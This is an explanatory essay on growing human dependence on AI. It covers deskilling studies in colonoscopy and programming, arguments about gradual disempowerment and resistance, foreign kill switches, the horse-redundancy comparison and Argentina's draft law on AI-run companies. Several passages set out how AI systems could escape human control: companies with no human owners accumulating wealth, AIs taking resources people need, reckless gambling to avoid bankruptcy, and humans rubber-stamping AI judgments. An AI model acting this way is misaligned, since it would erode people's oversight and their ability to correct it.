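The best-known evidence that skills fade with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well doctors did without the AI once they were used to it.

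Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, after which it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

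Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The difference of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers saw the fall in several centres and among most of the doctors.

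However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 afterwards. The doctors found only about 90 of these in the two periods together, so a real change could have gone unnoticed, but the figures give no sign that they missed more of them.

The study also could not establish that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal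 variation among the possible explanations. Its search found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only this study.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), a Norwegian trial, came closer to testing dependence because it took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimetres.

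| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. Six of the 13 doctors had lower rates at the end than at the start, five had higher rates and two were about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

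Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People may look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish result shows a lapse of attention that practice can correct, and clinics could stop using AI without lasting harm.

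But the Norwegian trial was a weak test of this. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. All 13 doctors had first learned to do colonoscopies without the trial's AI, so the trial says little about doctors who train with it from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied such doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that AI in early training improved the quality of their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

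Even a temporary decline in how well doctors work without AI could make a clinic more reliant on it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Taking that figure and their own 6-point drop at face value, a clinic that used AI for half its patients would gain 8.1 points for that half and lose 6 for the other, for an average gain of about one point. If it used AI for everyone, it would gain the full 8.1. The obvious response to doctors doing worse without AI is therefore to use it for every patient, but then nobody would find out whether the doctors could still work without it.

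### Programmers who learn with AI

A doctor who loses a skill might recover it with practice, but someone who never learned it can't. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named after this second problem, and adds that companies are hiring fewer of the junior workers it affects.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers that tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning. All had at least a year's experience with the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

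The group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and divided the people who had AI by how they used it.

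| What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, but ended by having the AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
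| Kept asking the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people who used the AI to understand the work averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. This suggests that people can use AI without giving up learning. But the participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners anyway.

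The experiment was short and the quiz followed immediately, so it doesn't show what anyone would know after a year of such work. The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The assistant was also old, based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents, which need fewer questions from the user, to reduce learning further.

The researchers had an unexpected difficulty in their early trials. In the first, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, they gave stricter instructions, and about a quarter still did. These were online workers with good reason to finish quickly, and most could presumably have done the work unaided. But the results suggest that an employer who wants staff to keep practising without AI may need to do more than tell them to.

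The ability to find errors matters most when people have to maintain code they did not write. Suppose an engineer can read 200 lines of code carefully in an hour, and a company's AI agents write 10,000 lines a day. Reading one day's code would take 50 hours, which is more than six engineers could do in an eight-hour day. If the company has two engineers, most of the code will go unread. The code may still work well, and the company can test whether it does. But if it fails and the AI can't repair it, the engineers will have to start by reading code that nobody at the company has understood.

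The larger question is whether whole professions are losing the ability to train their successors. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's work on a task but leaves their later unaided ability the same or worse. The results vary considerably with how people use the AI, and do not prove that it is eroding learning on a large scale. The paper argues that nobody can currently tell whether it is. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use skills they already have. For example, the number of loans a bank's analysts approve each day does not show whether its newest analysts could judge a loan alone.

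### Institutions that need people

So far the damage has been to people's ability to do without AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions may also stop needing people, which would make it much harder to reverse course. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI takes over people's roles in them. It would not require an AI to rebel or anyone to plan it.

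Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, but the researchers think another reason may be more important. States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders. Companies have needed people as workers and customers. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them rights.

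If AI does this work instead, an institution can neglect people and still prosper. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil revenue. Their governments need less tax from citizens and can use that money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

They describe several ways in which the change could reinforce itself. If students expect AI to take over credit analysis, few will spend years learning it. Banks will then struggle to find analysts and will use more AI, as the students expected. Companies that replace workers with AI also become richer, and can spend some of the money on persuading governments and the public to let them replace more workers.

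Attempts to help could also make people more dependent. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People would no longer have to fear poverty, but they would need the government's money. The government would get its own money from the companies, so it would need the people less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because everything would then depend on the state continuing to treat people well.

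In their most extreme scenario, people live like "cattle in an industrial farm", fed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Harari later used a cow in a new version of his comparison, but he mostly leaves out a reason this scenario gives for the animals having no say, which is that the farm doesn't need their cooperation.

The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway became a major oil exporter in the 1970s and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, so people who have such institutions when AI arrives may be able to keep them. But Norwegians also continued to work and pay taxes, and nobody knows how long democratic habits would last in a country whose government didn't need its citizens' work or taxes.

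Institutions still need people a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy and labour's share of national income at about 60 per cent. The later steps of their argument are forecasts of what would happen if such figures changed enormously. They admit that they have few ways to measure the change, and propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision.

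### Would people let this happen?

People might notice what was happening and fight it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues treat society as passive, describing many processes that speed up the loss of human influence and none that slow it down. He argues that in real societies, people who lose their work or their freedom organise, and their opponents organise in response.

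His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also points to recent resistance to AI, such as hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for limits on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, and may be better at organising than weavers were.

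Jedlička adds that people can react to AI before it arrives. A prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. By contrast, a prediction that AI will take control could make that outcome less likely, if enough people are frightened into preventing it. He uses the term "social singularity" for when the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. He also expects countries to go different ways, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. A country that kept people in charge could then serve as an example to the rest, although he does not develop this point.

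Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and that states with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. But they give much more attention to why resistance would fail than to how it might succeed. He is right that this makes their forecast of a permanent and worldwide loss of influence look more certain than it is.

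Jedlička's own examples are less reassuring than his argument requires. He concedes that the Luddites and the farm labourers often had little lasting effect, and factories and farms went on using machines. The screenwriters had more success because studios still needed their scripts, but people would lose that kind of leverage if institutions no longer needed their work. He also accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power, and that people could lose control of AI permanently.

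Germany's phase-out of nuclear power is a better example of reversal. Nuclear stations produced about 30 per cent of the country's electricity in 2000, when the government agreed with power companies to phase them out. After decades of protest and several changes of policy, the last three closed in April 2023. So a rich country can give up a technology it relied on heavily. But Germany had coal, gas, wind and solar power as alternatives, with engineers who knew how to run them, and the phase-out still took more than twenty years.

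This suggests that resistance works best before people have lost the alternatives. Jedlička thinks a society might drift for a long time along the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe and then suddenly erupt. An eruption could remove a government, but it could not immediately produce thousands of trained credit analysts or judges. The new government might have to keep the machines running, at least for a while, to pay pensions and keep the shops supplied.

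### When someone else can switch it off

Dependence carries an added risk if a foreign supplier controls the system. In *The next 50 years*, Harari observes that a Roman merchant who sold a sword to a Gothic tribe could not disable it afterwards, and that Queen Victoria could not disable British rifles in Afghanistan by pressing a button in London. But a country or company that supplies AI over a network can keep a "kill switch". If a government ran its army, tax office and hospitals on foreign AI, the supplier could threaten to stop all of them at once.

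Harari's example is Starlink, the American satellite internet service that Ukraine's army has used in its war with Russia. He says access was sometimes restricted or cut off, though he also calls the service an immense help to Ukraine. He thinks countries can still build alternatives to American and Chinese systems but have little time left to do so.

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable from 12 June until 1 July. The episode showed that a government can cut people off from a leading AI system at short notice. It was a weaker test of whether people can live without AI, since it affected only two models from one company for 19 days. A firm that moved its work to another model would have shown that it did not depend on Anthropic, but it might still have depended on AI. Only a firm that had to give the work back to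 people would have tested Harari's fourth premise.

Countries can protect themselves from being cut off by a foreign supplier more easily than from a general loss of skill. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Jedlička's examples are Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A government that has downloaded such a model can keep running it on its own computers whatever the developer decides. It might have to accept a less capable model, and it would still need chips, electricity and people to maintain the system.

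The comparison with horses also fits badly when a foreign government holds the kill switch. If an official in Washington or Beijing can turn off another country's tax office, people are still in control, though not the people that country would want. The country would be more like a colony, and colonies have often won independence, partly because their inhabitants understood who ruled them.

### Practising without the machine

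Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impossible. A bank could similarly let its analysts decide a random 5 per cent of loan applications without seeing the model's answer. This would keep them in practice and show whether they were getting worse. The bank could also check the model independently by later comparing the default rates on loans approved by the analysts and by the model.

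Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications a year and an analyst can decide five a day, or 1,100 in a working year. The analysts' share is 5,000 applications, so the bank needs about five analysts. About 455 applications arrive each working day, and if the model failed, the five analysts could decide only 25 of them. They would have to choose the most urgent and start training other staff. Practice of this sort can therefore preserve a skill quite cheaply, but it doesn't preserve the capacity to take over all the decisions at once, which would require about 91 analysts.

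People can take work back from machines only where they once did it and could do it again. Someone can still judge a loan from a payslip and a bank statement. But no team of people could take over a market in which AI agents make millions of trades a second in products that did not exist before them. People could close the market, but they would first need to know which pensions, mortgages and companies depended on it. Bainbridge discussed a similar problem in industrial plants that can fail within seconds, before an operator can react. She said that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build it if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

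## Do work, property, votes and law set humans apart from horses?

People who could no longer run a market without AI would still own property, vote and make laws, which horses have never done. Economists also compare people with horses when they make the redundancy argument, that machines may make human labour worthless. They have therefore long debated how far these differences would protect people.

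Either warning could come true without the other. A driver who loses her job to a self-driving lorry may understand what happened, while a well-paid banker may not understand how his bank makes its decisions. But redundancy would weaken people's control over institutions, because an employer can ignore a strike by workers it doesn't need.

### Horses as workers

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors arrived.

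Economists often answer that machines make goods cheaper, so consumers have money left to spend on other things, and making those things creates new jobs. DeLong pointed out in *What would “peak human” look like?* (2015) that, by the same reasoning, horses should have had a secure future. But their work stopped being worth the cost of their feed and care.

The theory of comparative advantage offers another, limited reassurance. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can't do everything at once. But the weaker party may still not earn enough to live on. If a horse's work is worth $80 a year once tractors arrive, and its feed and stable cost $100, its owner loses $20 a year by keeping it, even though the horse can still do something useful.

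The historian Matthew Lowenstein argued in a 2023 paper for the Hoover Institution that neither this kind of trade nor competition between AIs is likely to protect people. He emphasises the land that horses needed. In about 1915, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their harvested cropland to feed horses and mules. People were fond of horses, but not enough to keep giving up so much land for them. Lowenstein fears that very powerful AIs would have similar reasons to take resources that people need. His fear goes well beyond people becoming redundant, because it assumes that AIs have their own goals and control enough resources to pursue them.

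### Why railways needed more horses

American farms had about five times as many horses and mules in 1900 as in 1840, although some people in the nineteenth century expected canals, railways or even bicycles to replace the horse. The table gives rounded figures from the US census and the Department of Agriculture.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4 million |
| 1860 | 7 million |
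| 1900 | 21 million |
| 1920 | More than 25 million |
| 1930 | 19 million |
| 1940 | 14 million |
| 1950 | 8 million |
| 1960 | 3 million |

Lowenstein explains that trains replaced horses over long distances but brought so much more freight and passenger traffic that horses had more work at either end of the line. Suppose horses carry 1,000 tonnes of goods a year between two towns 100 miles apart, which is 100,000 tonne-miles of work. A railway then takes over 95 of those miles. If trade stays the same, horses lose 95 per cent of their work. But if cheap transport makes trade grow thirtyfold, horses carry 30,000 tonnes for five miles, which is 150,000 tonne-miles, or 50 per cent more than before.

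*The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a conference paper, adds that better farming made horses cheaper to feed. The country was also growing. It had roughly one farm horse or mule for every four people in both 1840 and 1900, so railways may have increased the number of people and farms more than each farm's need for horses.

The petrol engine was different because it could also cover the last five miles. According to Lowenstein, horses still kept some of their work until farmers had combine harvesters, lorries and good roads to market.

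In *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones emphasises how sudden the decline was. He writes that engines improved by a steady 20 per cent a decade for two centuries, and that 90 per cent of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The table shows a slower decline. The number of horses on farms fell by almost 60 per cent in those twenty years, and it took from 1920 to 1960 to fall by nearly 90 per cent.

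Jones is right, however, that steady progress can have sudden effects. Suppose a horse does a job for $1 and an engine does it for $6, but the engine's work per dollar rises by 20 per cent each decade. After 90 years the engine still costs $1.16 per job, so nobody has a reason to switch. Ten years later it costs 97 cents, and everybody has a reason to switch. Full employment today is therefore weak evidence that people will still have work in twenty years.

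People can do many more kinds of work than horses and can learn new ones. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, economists who study digital technology, discussed this in "Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015). They noted that people often want to deal with other people, for example when they need care or go to the theatre. They also thought people might do better than horses even if their labour lost its value, because people can own capital and vote.

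### Was ignorance the horses' problem?

American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and 3 million in 1960. Horses knew equally little about money in both years, so their ignorance can't explain the decline. Their numbers fell because their owners stopped needing them. A horse that understood the price of tractors might have foreseen this, but it would still have owned no land and had no right to refuse a sale.

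The number of horses also measures how useful they were to people, not how well they lived. Many horses in nineteenth-century cities worked until they collapsed. The United States now has six to seven million horses, kept mostly for sport and leisure, and many live better than those city horses did. Similarly, people could lose their economic value and still live comfortably if someone else chose to provide for them.

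Being needed did not give horses any power either. In the autumn of 1872, an influenza-like disease spread through most of the horses in North America. Streetcars stopped and goods piled up at railway stations. In Boston, firefighters had to drag their engines by hand to a fire that destroyed more than 700 buildings. Horses could not use the cities' dependence on them to demand shorter hours, whereas a union whose members could stop a whole city would probably have won most of its demands.

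This gives Harari a partial reply. Horses can't strike because they can't understand that their owners need them, or agree on a plan with other horses. So their lack of understanding does contribute to their lack of power. But they would need to understand how to bargain, which is much simpler than finance. Dockers have won strikes without knowing how their employers financed their ships.

### Would owning property protect people?

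If machines did all the work, the people who owned them could live on the profits. American households own about $170 trillion, or roughly $500,000 a person. If that wealth were shared equally and returned 4 per cent a year, each person would receive $20,000 a year.

But the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of that wealth, or $25,000 a person, which would bring in $1,000 a year. DeLong was worried about people who own no property, and other people's wealth does not by itself help them. Governments could tax wealth and share the proceeds, but people would then depend on their votes for protection.

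The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more general objection in a 2025 essay, "Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment". He argues that even the owners of capital could lose power if AI systems did all the productive work and made the decisions about it. He compares them to landed aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, who began with most of the wealth and a great deal of political power but lost ground to merchants and manufacturers.

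The comparison is a good one because British landowners declined without anyone confiscating their estates. They still had their legal rights when cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s, but their rents fell and many eventually sold up. However, some families who invested in railways, mines or city property stayed rich for generations. People who own shares in AI companies would be more like these families.

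To stay rich, though, an owner has to know whether a manager is doing a good job. Suppose a saver's AI adviser moves her pension into a fund run by another AI, which charges 2 per cent a year. If the investments earn 5 per cent before the charge, £100,000 grows to about £326,000 in 40 years, compared with about £704,000 without the charge. She can compare charges today because she knows what a fund is. If the costs were hidden in trades that no human could assess, she would still legally own her savings but might never learn how much she had lost. Here Harari's worry about incomprehension weakens the economists' reassurance.

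### Would votes protect people?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that voters can still make AI a political issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The news outlet Transformer reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while those supporting AI safety did well. It thought AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become more likely.

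This is evidence that people can organise while governments and companies still need them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who write about AI and society, argue that states and companies would have less reason to invest in people, or listen to them, if AI did the work instead. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but Drago and Laine give particular attention to remedies, including AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and wider ownership of the technology.

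The US government still depends heavily on people's earnings. In 2024 about 84 per cent of federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes, though some of that was tax on investments. If the share fell to 20 per cent because AI companies paid for nearly everything, Drago and Laine would expect politicians to become less responsive.

Pensioners show that people can keep political power after employers stop needing them. Most do no paid work and few could fight in a war, but democratic governments spend large sums on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. However, workers have their own reasons to support pensioners, since they have older relatives and expect to grow old themselves, so people might find it harder to keep political power in a country where almost nobody worked.

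Elections might also continue without giving people much influence. Voters can replace a finance minister, but if both candidates would follow the same AI system's advice on interest rates and taxes, the result will have little effect on those policies.

### Humans write the laws and build the machines

People wrote the laws that AI systems work under, and engineers choose how to train those systems. A parliament can ban a product or break up a company. Horses had no part in drafting the laws about them, so comparing human lawmakers with horses seems strange.

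But people can keep their formal authority after someone else has started making the decisions. In Britain, ministers gradually took over the monarch's decisions, but every act of Parliament still needs the monarch's approval. No law has abolished the power to refuse, though no monarch has used it since Queen Anne in 1708.

Something similar could happen to a court that used AI to draft its judgments. If a judge signed 1,000 drafts in a row without changes, the drafts might all be excellent, or the judge might have stopped reading them. The court could find out by planting errors, as airports do when they test baggage screeners by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. If the court put serious mistakes into 20 drafts and the judge caught 19, she would still be deciding cases, but if she caught only three, the AI would be deciding most of them, even if she kept the legal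 authority to do so. The court would have to remove the planted errors before issuing the judgments.

Building the machines gives people similar power, with similar limits. Engineers can retrain a model that behaves badly, but only if they notice the behaviour and their employer is willing to accept the cost. As they use AI to write and test more of the next model, they may also approve work they haven't examined.

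### Why Harari worries about legal persons

A legal person is an entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue. Adults can normally do all three, and so can companies. According to dig.watch's transcript, Harari told his audience at Davos that New Zealand has recognised rivers as legal persons and India has recognised certain gods. He said the personhood of companies, rivers and gods was a legal fiction because human executives, shareholders or trustees made the decisions, whereas an AI could make them itself.

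In *The next 50 years*, the interviewer asked Harari which decision humanity would be unable to take back. He chose legal personhood for AI. He compared it to letting a fox into the chicken coop, because AIs are good at the financial and legal work that personhood would let them do.

Someone could register such a company, give it some money and let an AI agent use its bank account and sign contracts in its name. The agent might sell translations, rent computers, hire a human lawyer and pay the company's taxes. If the company earned £300,000 a year and spent £180,000, it would have £90,000 left after paying 25 per cent tax on its £120,000 profit. An ordinary company could pay this to its shareholders, who could also dismiss the manager, but this company would have no human owners. It could spend all the money on growing, and only a court or a public authority could stop it.

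American law might already allow something close to this. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave. Many states dissolve such a company if it has no members for 90 days, so Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that say AI cannot be a legal person, but it is not clear that these laws would stop a company from following a program's decisions.

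### What Argentina has proposed

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new legal category, the "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, in a *Financial Times* article on 4 June 2026. Futurism quotes him as saying that human shareholders could take part "but are not required". A few days earlier, his government had sent Congress a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972.

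The draft law is less radical than the article. Under Article 14 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), a company counts as automated if AI agents or autonomous algorithms carry out its business and it needs no human staff for ordinary operations. It must declare this in its statutes and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its AI causes harm, the company pays from its own assets.

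Under the draft, the company is the legal person, and the AI is only the means by which it operates. Harari was therefore wrong, at least going by the draft, to say in *The next 50 years* that Argentina had announced legal personhood for AIs themselves. Article 1 requires one or more persons to form the company. Article 24 allows those persons to be companies, so a chain of companies could separate an automated company from any human owner, although somebody would still have to start the chain.

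The bill also creates a type of company modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which is run by computer code on a shared digital ledger. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even this type needs a human representative and a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations while it is being set up. Where anti-money-laundering rules apply, it also needs a human compliance officer.

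The government retreated further on 19 August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need someone responsible for it, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She spoke of physical, human control, but also said that the board should include at least one "persona jurídica", or legal person, able to supervise automated systems. If the final wording lets a company fill this role, one automated company might be able to supervise another.

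The Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September. The bill was still awaiting approval late that month, and Pessarini (2026) reported in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* that experts feared it would turn the country into a laboratory where AI escaped punishment.

### Who pays when an AI company causes harm?

Milei answered Harari on 18 June in an official statement, Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI companies are riskier than others, people have more need for an identifiable company whose assets they can claim. He prefers such a claim to no protection at all. Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) reports that Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's companies inspectorate, would go further and make AI itself a legal person in order to regulate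 it. Vítolo also thinks the press has exaggerated what the bill would do.

But a legal claim against a company can recover only what the company owns. Suppose an automated company has $100,000 and finds a strategy that earns an extra $20,000 a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year. The company can lose only its $100,000, so its own expected loss is $1,000 a year, far less than the $20,000 it gains. Human-run companies have the same incentive, and governments often deal with it by requiring insurance. An insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge at least $500,000 a year, and the company would drop the strategy.

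The risk of prison also gives managers a personal reason to avoid crime. Milei replied that humans cheat as well, and that nobody abolished companies after the fraud at the American energy firm Enron. But Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, spent about twelve years in custody. Nobody could have imprisoned a program that committed the same fraud, although a court could perhaps imprison a person who had instructed it to do so.

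Harari argued that an AI might be reckless because it can't go to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei considered this a contradiction, because an AI that feared bankruptcy so much should be more careful than a human executive. This is a fair point about Harari's argument, but it gives little reason to trust companies run by AIs. A company that is about to fail anyway may gamble everything on a small chance of survival. And if someone can copy the AI into a new company, bankruptcy needn't be like death.

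Milei and Harari also disagree about the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had used as a model. Harari pointed out that it burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Milei replied that the company could do this only because the Dutch state had given it powers to wage war and govern territory that no Argentine company would have. He is right about that difference, but a company without soldiers can still influence a government. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, American companies have been free to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising, and a successful AI company might spend heavily to prevent the repeal of the law that created it.

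Other critics object to the principle. In *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff*, the lawyer Mauricio París (2026) called full legal personality for entities without consciousness or morality "a surrender of the law to technology". According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that rights or legal personhood for AI could make it harder to see which humans are responsible. He wanted humans to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and said the world needed institutions, above all international ones, to apply principles that were already known.

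París's objection is less persuasive than the pope's, because ordinary companies have no consciousness or morality either. Responsibility is a more practical question. Under Article 18 of the Argentine draft, a company's owners normally risk only the money they agreed to invest. Article 3 lets a court make them pay more if someone used the company to break the law, and the victim doesn't have to prove intent to harm. That could work well against a careless owner, but it wouldn't help if the owner was another automated company with no money.

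### Is personhood the decisive step?

Refusing to make AI a legal person would not stop machines from running institutions. A bank with a human board could hand its decisions to AI agents without any new law, and people could come to depend on a bank they do not understand, as Harari fears.

Personhood would matter more for property. When a machine-run bank has human shareholders, its profits eventually go to people, who can also vote to replace the board. A company with no human owners could keep everything it earned. Suppose such companies started with 1 per cent of a country's wealth and grew by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's wealth grew by 3 per cent. They would own half the country's wealth after about 70 years, or after about 30 if they grew by 20 per cent a year.

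A parliament could tax or dissolve these companies long before then, so Harari overstates his case when he treats the decision as irreversible. But the decision would be harder to undo in a country whose pension funds had lent them money. Governments also usually recognise companies formed abroad, so a country that refused to allow companies without humans might still have to decide whether to let foreign ones trade.

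International standards against money laundering already require a bank that opens an account for a company to identify the people who ultimately own or control it. If the bank can't find any, it has to record a senior manager instead. The bank would have no one to record for a company with no human owners or managers, so governments could keep such a company out of the banking system by leaving the rule as it is.
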